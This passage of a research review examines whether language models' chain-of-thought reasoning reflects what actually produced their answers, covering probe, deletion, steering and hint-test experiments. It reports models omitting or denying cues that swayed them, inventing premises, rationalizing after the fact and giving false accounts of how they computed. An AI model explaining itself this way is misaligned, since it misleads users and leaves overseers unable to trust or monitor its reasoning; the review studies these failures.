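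Cutting the reasoning short is a less reliable test than adding a mistake to it. The last sentences of the reasoning usually state the answer, so when they are removed, the model may answer differently only because it has no stated answer to copy. But the eight tasks ranked in almost the same order on both tests, so copying probably doesn't explain the differences between tasks.

A model's answers can also depend on reasoning that does little to improve them. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other task except algebra. We should expect this if answers can be based on bad reasons as well as good ones.

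Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, larger models and easier sums made the answer more likely to be the same with and without reasoning. A chain of thought may be of little use to a model that can already answer the question confidently.

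### Answers that a probe can read in advance

Lanham and colleagues had no independent evidence of how the model reached its answers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such evidence in the activations of five instruction-tuned models with about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima
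- whether an action is socially appropriate
- whether a statement about sport is plausible
- whether a statement follows from clues about the order of three things.

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues used a probe at the final colon, before the model had written any reasoning, to predict its eventual answer. They measured the probe's success by the probability that it scores a random question the model will answer "yes" higher than a random one it will answer "no". A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

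They then either replaced the whole chain of reasoning with an ellipsis or had GPT-5 edit it slightly so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. For each model and task, they did this for 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe score | Answers changed by deletion | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
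| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgements | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most. For instance, reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B on these questions from 65.4% to 89.6%. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answers to these questions during the chain of thought, as in case A.

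However, deletion rarely changed the answers to these logic questions. One model, Qwen 2.5 3B, kept all 50 of its answers, even though the probe's score for it was only 0.69. Perhaps the model can work out the order of three things at the last moment if it has to answer without a chain. The written deduction might then have produced the original answer, with a quick internal calculation as a backup. Or the probe, which looks for a single direction in the activations, may have missed an answer that was already there. So an answer's survival alone doesn't show that the model had settled it in advance, because the answer may have been overdetermined or had a backup.

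The anachronism questions provide better evidence of pre-committed answers. The probe was almost perfect and deletion changed few answers, but wrong reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the chain but "held defeasibly", meaning the model can still revise them.

Wrong reasoning removes the original reason and also gives the model a new reason for the opposite answer, so the last column doesn't show that these answers were based on the original reasoning. Similarly, Miss Knowit would stop believing that Mansour is guilty if a reliable witness gave him an alibi, but it doesn't follow that her belief was based on anything the witness had said before. Deletion is the better test of whether the original reasoning supported the answer, and it suggests that the model didn't need that reasoning on most anachronism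 questions. Cox and colleagues counted only changes of answer, so the reasoning may still have made the answer more probable.

### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the direction the probe found affects the answer. They calculated a direction **w** by subtracting the average activations before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers. They then steered the model, which means they replaced its activations **x** at one layer with **x** + α**w** while it wrote its reasoning and answer. A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

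Steering along **w** changed answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions, especially in the two largest models. This is evidence that the direction affects the answer. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from biasing the choice of the last word. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the model states its answer.

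When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often went wrong in one of two ways. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the answer. For example, a model steered towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi wrote that he is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand but then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

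In a random sample of 200 steered chains, an AI judge classified 108 as containing both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It classified the other five as sound, presumably by mistake. When it judged the same chains again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

The limes example resembles case C, because the model wrote premises that supported one answer and then gave the other. Confabulation is harder to classify. Steering may have led the model to write that Messi plays basketball, and that false premise may then have led to the answer. If so, the answer is based on the premise, even though the premise is a bad one. Similarly, a person's wish can make her misread the evidence, and she may then rely on her misreading. We could test this by correcting the invented premise while still steering the model, and checking whether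 its answer changes back.

Both failures occurred under steering, so they don't tell us how often models reason this way when nobody interferes.

### Errors that carry through to the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in a model's chain of reasoning and let the model continue from there. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, used only chains that had led to a correct answer, and collected 21,238 continuations. They counted an error as carried through if the model followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer.

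| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Errors carried through |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The last figure is probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong. Two people checked a random sample and found rates of 0%, 15% and 24%, which are in the same order but have smaller differences.

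The comparison between tasks is also confounded, because Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations in the mathematics problems but inserted false claims in the others. They therefore also tested false claims on school mathematics, where the errors carried through in only 6.5% of continuations, and changed numbers on a harder arithmetic task, where they carried through in 64.5%. Difficulty clearly matters, but the kind of error can matter a great deal too, since false claims carried through in only 18.6% of continuations on the same hard arithmetic task. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, a figure that does not reflect this large difference.

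The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from the general-knowledge questions. They all had the same format, and Jia and Mu inserted the same kinds of error throughout, but the rate at which errors were carried through ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called global facts. Difficulty also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets of questions and carried errors through more often on each.

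When a model follows a changed number to a wrong answer, the result resembles case A. Some of the false claims are less informative because they only assert that a wrong option is right, and a model that accepts such a claim may be copying a verdict rather than reasoning from a premise. Jia and Mu also counted any wrong answer, even if it was not the one the error should have produced. But they found that words from the inserted error reappeared more often in the continuations that went wrong, which suggests that the models were usually responding to it.

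A right answer despite the error is harder to interpret, because the model could write more reasoning after the corrupted step. In 94.5% of the continuations on school mathematics, the model passed over the error without comment, and Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks a model ignores its own reasoning. But suppose someone changes "7 × 13 = 91" to "7 × 13 = 81", and the model continues, "So 91 has the factors 7 and 13." The model has ignored the corrupted line, but its answer may depend on the line it has just written. To show that the answer didn't depend on the chain, we would have to corrupt that new line as well, or prevent the model from writing it.

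Early errors in the chain carried through more often than late ones, in 33.5% of continuations compared with 22.5%. The correct steps before a late error may already be enough to support the answer, though the late step might still have contributed in the original chain.

### Steps with little effect of their own

Some steps in a chain of thought may contribute to the answer while others do nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in eleven models, the largest with 1.1 trillion parameters. They stopped the chain right after a step *s* and asked the model for its answer. They then did the same after slightly changing the numbers in *s*, in the steps *C* before it, or in both.

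Let *y* be the answer that the model gives after its full chain, and let *s*′ and *C*′ be the altered versions. Zhao and colleagues calculate two differences:

- necessity: *N* = P(*y* | *C*, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*, *s*′)
- sufficiency: *S* = P(*y* | *C*′, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*′, *s*′)

A step's score is (|*N*| + |*S*|)/2. Necessity (*N*) measures the effect of spoiling the step while leaving the others alone, which is close to the loss question. Sufficiency (*S*) is closer to the replacement question, because it measures the step's effect when the earlier steps are faulty. A step that only duplicates earlier ones can therefore get a high score.

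Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6 35B were decorative.

The measure can miss a step's influence on later steps. Early in a long calculation, a model may have almost no chance of giving the right answer, whether the latest step is right or wrong. That step will then score close to zero even if every later step builds on it. This may help explain why most decorative steps were intermediate calculations and why later steps scored higher on average.

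A pruning experiment partly addresses this objection. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another model's chains, and the model kept most of its accuracy. However, the model had written the remaining steps with the deleted ones in its context, so the remaining steps might contain results from the deleted ones. The answer could still depend indirectly on a deleted step, just as Sally's last conclusion depended on her first premise.

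Zhao and colleagues therefore have better evidence from a model they trained on 300 pruned chains. On new problems of the same kind, its reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. The trained model is a different network from the original, but the result suggests that many of the original steps were unnecessary even for writing the others. An answer can still be based on the steps that matter, just as a juror might list six pieces of evidence but believe the verdict because of two.

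### Shared concepts and their effects

A possible alternative to this editing is to check whether the same concepts are active in the network with and without a chain of thought. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, using five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into many features, and treated the features as concepts. They compared the concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain. Then they removed the shared concepts from the direct answer's activations and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

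The two sets of concepts generally overlapped a good deal, but the amount of overlap poorly predicted the effect of removing them. When the overlap was above the median, the effect was also above the median only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Wang and colleagues interpret a large fall in probability as evidence that the chain is faithful, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is based on the chain. They included only questions on which the direct answer and the answer after reasoning agreed, and they examined the activations at the point of answering. A feature that represented only the chosen option could be active in both cases, and removing it would lower the answer's probability whatever the model's reasons were. Removing the shared concepts after a chain of thought had similarly large effects, but the same problem arises.

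### Larger reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, may depend on them more than other models do. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, their probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms. Steering had almost no effect on the answers, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out their answers mostly within the chain.

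*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting short passages into a model's reasoning changes its outputs. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly despite errors inserted into their reasoning. These results seem to conflict, but both make sense if a model uses its reasoning and also checks it. It could follow an inserted passage on one question and repair an error on another.

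In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the chain of reasoning in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At each stage, they used a probe to predict the final answer, and they cut the chain short and made the model answer. In a third method, another AI model read only the text to judge whether it indicated an answer yet.

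On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much less accurate and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's, where zero means equal rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on general knowledge and only 0.012 on science. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

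When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence throughout. This is close to case C if the repeated reasoning had no effect on the answer.

On a question about the programming language Python, the model changed its answer. At first it favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. Then the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to the correct answer. So an answer that a probe can read with high confidence may still change before the model states it. It is unclear whether the remark about Python 3 caused the change or reflected one that had already happened in the activations. Boppana and colleagues looked for a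 general pattern in the timing of such changes, but their results differed between models and tasks.

The effect of model size also depends on what we measure. Probes could read the answers of the largest DeepSeek model earlier than those of smaller models trained from it. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models often depend less on their chains of thought. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally write fewer decorative steps. A larger model may know more answers in advance and also waste fewer steps when it needs to reason. If so, a newer model may rely on its reasoning for hard problems but settle in advance many questions that an older model had to work out.

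### Early answers that have reasons

An early answer is not necessarily a case C. The probes in these experiments learned to predict the answer, not the reason for it. When Cox and colleagues translated the direction for anachronisms into words, the results tended to be general concepts such as "impossible". A model that reads about a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima may already represent, at the colon, that iPhones did not exist in 1945. If that state produced the answer, the case is closer to D than to C. To test this, researchers would have to locate the representation of the iPhone's date and alter it.

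The written reason may also have come to support the answer alongside whatever first determined it, as Sally's reasons worked alongside her wish. To check, researchers could run the two tests proposed for the user's remark. They would delete the chain of reasoning, first leaving the activations that carry the early answer unchanged and then weakening them.

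## Experiments on influences the explanation leaves out

Corrupting a step of the reasoning, as Jia and Mu did, can show whether the reasoning affects the answer, but not whether something outside the reasoning does too. In case B, the user's remark produces the answer, but the explanation leaves the remark out, as Lehrer's lawyer might leave out the cards in court. Researchers look for such omissions with the hint test, in which they plant a cue and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

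### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a different option, say B.
3. Keep only the runs in which the model switched to B.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those runs acknowledges the cue.

If a model switches to the hinted option on 150 questions and acknowledges the cue on 60 of them, its acknowledgment rate is 40%. Questions on which it would have chosen the hinted option anyway don't count, because the cue may not have influenced those answers.

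Some switches to the hinted answer may happen by chance, and we can estimate how many by counting switches to the other wrong options. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) guarded against chance switches with more sampling. They asked each question 100 times with the cue and 100 without it, and kept only questions on which the cue made the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more likely.

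Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young recounts, they planted biases such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought didn't mention it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of cue on general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the switched answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the cue was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omission.

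### Results on newer models

Young used the same six kinds of cue on twelve reasoning models with published weights. Across 10,276 switched answers, the models acknowledged the cue 69.7% of the time. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate.

The table shows five of the six cues. The sixth, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, rarely changed an answer. One scoring method asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other searched for keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

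| What the cue told the model | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgment | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen B in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found B | 79.4% | 88.4% |

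The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The models nearly always used words that suggested they had noticed it, but Sonnet classified the reasoning as relying on it only about half the time. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" has mentioned the cue without giving it as a reason.

Such differences make it hard to compare rates across studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues', but Young's cues were more explicit and his judge may have been more lenient. The provider may also have updated the model. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is more informative because both scores come from the same test.

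Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords acknowledging the cue. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning chains but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but short answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the cue.

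In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, cues about the user's outlook. In a scenario about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, for instance, the cue indicated whether the user was liberal or conservative. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. They were either plain summaries or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views. For answers that matched the user's outlook, Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

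Every model stated this decision less often when the cue came through a tool instead of a user message, and also when it had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

Some of the explanations that omit the cue may be accurate, because the cue may not have influenced the answer. Each scenario had cues for both sides, so an answer that took a side for an unrelated reason would match the cue about half the time. Pooled across the models, answers matched the cue in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the kind of cue. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue. But answers matched the cue least often when it was raw material from a tool, which the models also disclosed least, so they may have disclosed it less partly because it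 influenced them less.

### Ordinary questions without a planted cue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unmentioned influences without planting any. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer was yes for exactly one question in each pair. Each model answered every question ten times.

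A pair counted as unfaithful if the model did at least 50 percentage points better on one question than on the other, and its errors fitted a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rates ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These rates are shares of all pairs, whereas the hint test counts only answers that a cue apparently changed. The lower rates therefore don't mean that models are more open about ordinary influences than about cues.

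In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, writing that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, writing that comparing places on different continents this way made no practical sense. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

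Arcuschin and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalization, but they acknowledge another possibility. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model gave different facts but the same type of argument, for example by giving the same film two release dates. The wording of the question may have affected which date the model recalled, and the date may then have produced the answer. If so, the answer was based on the date, even though the date was false. This doesn't explain the roughly 18% of pairs in which the model changed its argument but not its facts. Probes also detected some of the model's bias towards yes or no in its activations before the reasoning began.

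They found another kind of omission in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. On one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but its text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

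### Training models to mention the cue

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning based on correct answers raised the rate of acknowledgment only modestly before the rate levelled off. Training that directly rewards disclosure has raised it more.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict what the first model would have answered without the cue. They rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions, so the first model earned less reward if its reasoning left out a cue's influence or claimed an influence that the cue didn't have. When the reasoning was misleading, they had the model rewrite it to state the cue's influence, and trained the model on the new version.

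The training raised the second model's score by 35 points on a measure that combines detecting influence with avoiding false alarms. But the improvement didn't carry over to cues that argue against an option, so the models may have learned a fairly narrow habit. Larger models were no better before the training, though they gained more from it. Hase and Potts didn't try to stop models from relying on cues, so a trained model may defer to the professor as often as before and just disclose it more often.

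Instructing models to disclose influences has been less reliable. Gema and colleagues told models to attribute relevant information to its source and say how it had shaped the answer. This reduced the difference in undisclosed influence between user messages and tools on seven models but increased it on four. On three Qwen models, the difference shrank mainly because the models disclosed cues in the user's message less often. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 percentage points.

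### Replacing reasons and directing the search for them

If a model switches to the hinted option much more often than chance would explain, the hint influenced its answers. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is then incomplete, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the stated reasons may still have contributed. Denying the hint is worse than omitting it, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes findings that reasoning models sometimes write that they see no hint in a question while using one.

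In case B, the model adds 7 × 13 only to support the user's remark. The same remark might instead prompt a model to look for a factor, find 7 × 13, and answer "not prime" because of it. Either way, the model might have answered differently without the remark, which its explanation might not mention. But the answer is based on the factorization only if the model found it first and answered because of it.

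A cue replaces the stated reasons if it produces the answer without them. It directs the search for reasons if it leads the model to find or use the reasons it states, and those reasons then produce the answer. Similarly, Mansour's suspicious looks might prompt a juror to study the fingerprints more carefully. If the fingerprints then convince her, her belief is based on them, even if she would not have studied them as carefully if he had looked friendlier.

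*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* offers two kinds of evidence that reasoning may still matter when it doesn't mention a cue. The weaker kind comes from repeated sampling, where there was a nearly 90% chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B would mention the professor cue. This shows that the model can report the cue, but not what the reasoning did in chains that left it out. The automatic judge was also poor at detecting mentions, since only 36% of those it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones.

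The better evidence comes from exchanging the reasoning between prompts. Let *x* be the question and *x*′ the same question with a cue pointing to B. Let *c* be the reasoning the model writes for *x*, and *c*′ the reasoning it writes for *x*′ without mentioning the cue. We can then calculate two effects:

- direct effect: P(B | *x*′, *c*) − P(B | *x*, *c*)
- indirect effect: P(B | *x*, *c*′) − P(B | *x*, *c*)

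The direct effect is how much the cue changes the answer when the reasoning stays the same, and the indirect effect is how much the changed reasoning alters the answer once the cue is removed. These invented probabilities of answering B show what we would expect in clear cases.

| Prompt | Reasoning | Cue replaces the reasons | Cue directs the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | Written without the cue | 10% | 10% |
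| Cue | Written without the cue | 85% | 15% |
| No cue | Written with the cue | 15% | 85% |
| Cue | Written with the cue | 90% | 90% |

Results were mixed in three real models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The professor cue often had direct and indirect effects of similar size. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata gave the answer, which suggests replacement. The indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option, which suggests that this cue worked more through the reasoning.

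However, an indirect effect might come from the model copying a verdict that *c*′ already contains. Macar and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this. They took reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter model had written under the influence of a professor cue it didn't mention, and added it one sentence at a time to the same question without the cue. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more likely gradually. If the model were copying a final verdict, we might expect a sudden increase at one sentence. The cue also made the model reconsider less often, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less frequently in its reasoning.

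Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". But they selected chains that ended in the hinted answer, and such chains would probably favour that answer even if the model had written them without a cue. The experiment therefore shows that a cue can influence the answer through the reasoning, but not how much of the cue's influence works this way.

We would need a further step to test whether a particular reason was a basis for the answer. In the 91 example, we could move the model's reasoning to a conversation without the user's remark and delete any statement of the verdict. We would then replace 7 × 13 = 91 with an irrelevant product of the same length. If the replacement made "not prime" much less likely, the remark probably had its effect by leading the model to the factorization.

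A cue that influences which reasons a model considers can still be objectionable. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates with the same résumé but different names. The names affected which considerations came up in the reasoning, and this helped explain biases in the decisions. If a model rejects someone as overqualified but wouldn't have raised that point about a candidate with another name, the rejection may be based on the stated reason and still be discriminatory.

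### People who leave out an influence

People also give reasons that omit what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they usually found the solution within a minute, though most didn't credit his hint. The hint directed their search, but their reason for adding the weight was still that a weighted cord would swing within reach.

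Nisbett and Wilson also asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nicholas Christenfeld found in 1995 that people choosing among identical items tended to favour the middle, so the preference for the rightmost item is not universal.

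The interpretation is also disputed. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that position may not have been the immediate cause of the choice. The shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the one before. If so, position affected the order in which they compared the stockings, but their reason for choosing a pair was how good it seemed.

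## Experiments on explanations written after the answer

A model asked how it reached an answer may report what produced it, as in case D, or construct a justification only then, as in case B. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which describes the experiment that swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, also compares one such explanation with the model's activations. The model answered 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how it got this, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

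Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different process inside the network, in which two paths ran in parallel. One path estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits and applied the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The researchers also tested the last-digit path on a text where the model had to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year of a journal volume. When they replaced the pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using that pattern.

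The model's explanation is a good proof that the sum is 95 but a false account of how the model calculated it. It is right that 6 and 9 mattered, but both digits are in the question, so this doesn't show that the model was reporting an internal state. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding.

One example from one model doesn't show that all such explanations are false. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so it could have missed a carrying step. Also, "How did you get that?" is a question about method rather than reasons. A woman may be right that she believes her friend is at the door because she saw his face, even if she doesn't know how her brain recognizes faces. Similarly, a model that misdescribes how it adds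 could still be right that it called a bill wrong because 36 and 59 make 95.

How often an explanation could be a case D depends on how often models have reasons when they answer immediately. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suspects that they usually don't. In a dialogue about GPT-4 and Claude 3, he argues that an immediate answer mostly combines what people have written on the subject, with more weight on relevant and reliable sources. For example, a model may answer that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without having evaluated the proof. Evans allows that a model can do some reasoning internally before it writes anything, and the Texas and California experiment is good evidence that this happens.

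### Predicting the answers to altered questions

An explanation that accurately describes what produced an answer should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. Suppose a model explains that 91 is not prime because it is 7 × 13. An observer who trusts this explanation will predict that the model will call 97 prime, even if the user says it isn't. In case B, the model would probably agree with the user, and the prediction would be wrong.

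Counterfactual Simulation Training, the method that made models more likely to disclose planted cues, uses this test. Hase and Potts applied the test to reasoning written before the answer, but it would also work for explanations written afterwards. They planted cues and also had an AI model alter questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. As before, a second model, the simulator, used the original answer and reasoning to predict what the model that wrote them would answer. Hase and Potts kept only altered questions on which the simulator and that model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed just by solving the problem.

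A simulator might also succeed by using the original answer and ignoring the reasoning. Hase and Potts therefore had it make a second prediction without the reasoning. On each question, the benefit of the reasoning is

1[correct with the reasoning] − 1[correct without it],

where 1[…] is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't. The benefit is 1 if the reasoning helped, −1 if it misled the simulator and 0 if it made no difference. The training gives more weight to examples where the reasoning helped or misled.

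The training worked much better for planted cues than for other changes. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the cue's effects before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. On the altered questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of four sets of these questions, the average benefit of the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On the other two, the model's answers became easier to predict, but its reasoning didn't become more informative. Training on one kind of change didn't improve results on the other.

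An explanation can pass the test without being a case D. The school method and the process inside Claude both predict the right answer to almost any sum. To tell them apart, we need questions on which they would produce different mistakes. Adding 36 and 52 requires no carrying, so a model that sometimes forgot to carry would not make that mistake here, but a model with a poor rough estimate might answer 78 or 98.

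A model can also learn to predict its own behavior without observing what happens inside it. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman had eaten the donut her husband was saving, and the user thought it was no big deal. After training, the model wrote that it would normally disagree but would adjust its answer to the user's view. This explanation was much more honest than the one it gave before training. However, the model may only have learned that it tends to agree with users, which an outside observer could also notice. And since it wrote the explanation before the answer, the sentence about adjusting its answer may have helped to cause that answer.

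### Whether the explanation depends on the internal state

An accurate explanation might not depend on the state it describes. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) attributes this worry to Morris and Plunkett, who point out that a separate structure in the network might happen to match the state. In case D, by contrast, the state that produces the answer should also help produce the explanation.

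Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for such a shared cause. They trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as choosing for Gregor Samsa between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other features. Each character had randomly generated preferences, which the models could learn only from examples of choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't work out the weights from them.

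Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models from the same family also learned to choose well, but their reports didn't become accurate in this way.

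Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. All the models chose well, but only one in each pair reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The match between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 is a perfect match. As a check, the researchers activated only the parts most important for one task and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the training's effect.

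This is good evidence that choices and accurate reports can have a common cause. But the scores of the two groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from what drives its choices. The experiment also concerns lasting preferences, while explaining a particular answer would require a model to report a state that was active when it gave that answer.

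Other researchers alter a model's internal state and check whether its report about that state changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the report to depend on the state in this way and calls this dependence "grounding". If a model describes itself as a transformer only because its developers trained it to, the description is accurate but not grounded.

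In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions in a model's activations that, on average over many texts, make the model more likely to write a particular word at some point. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the direction for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When they replaced this direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

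The researchers partly guaranteed that result by choosing the directions for their effect on what the model writes. So they also split the model's fuller representation of each concept into the part that lay along these directions and the rest. The first part accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest succeeded in 5%, even when the researchers made the changes equally large. A model may therefore be able to report only a small part of what it represents.

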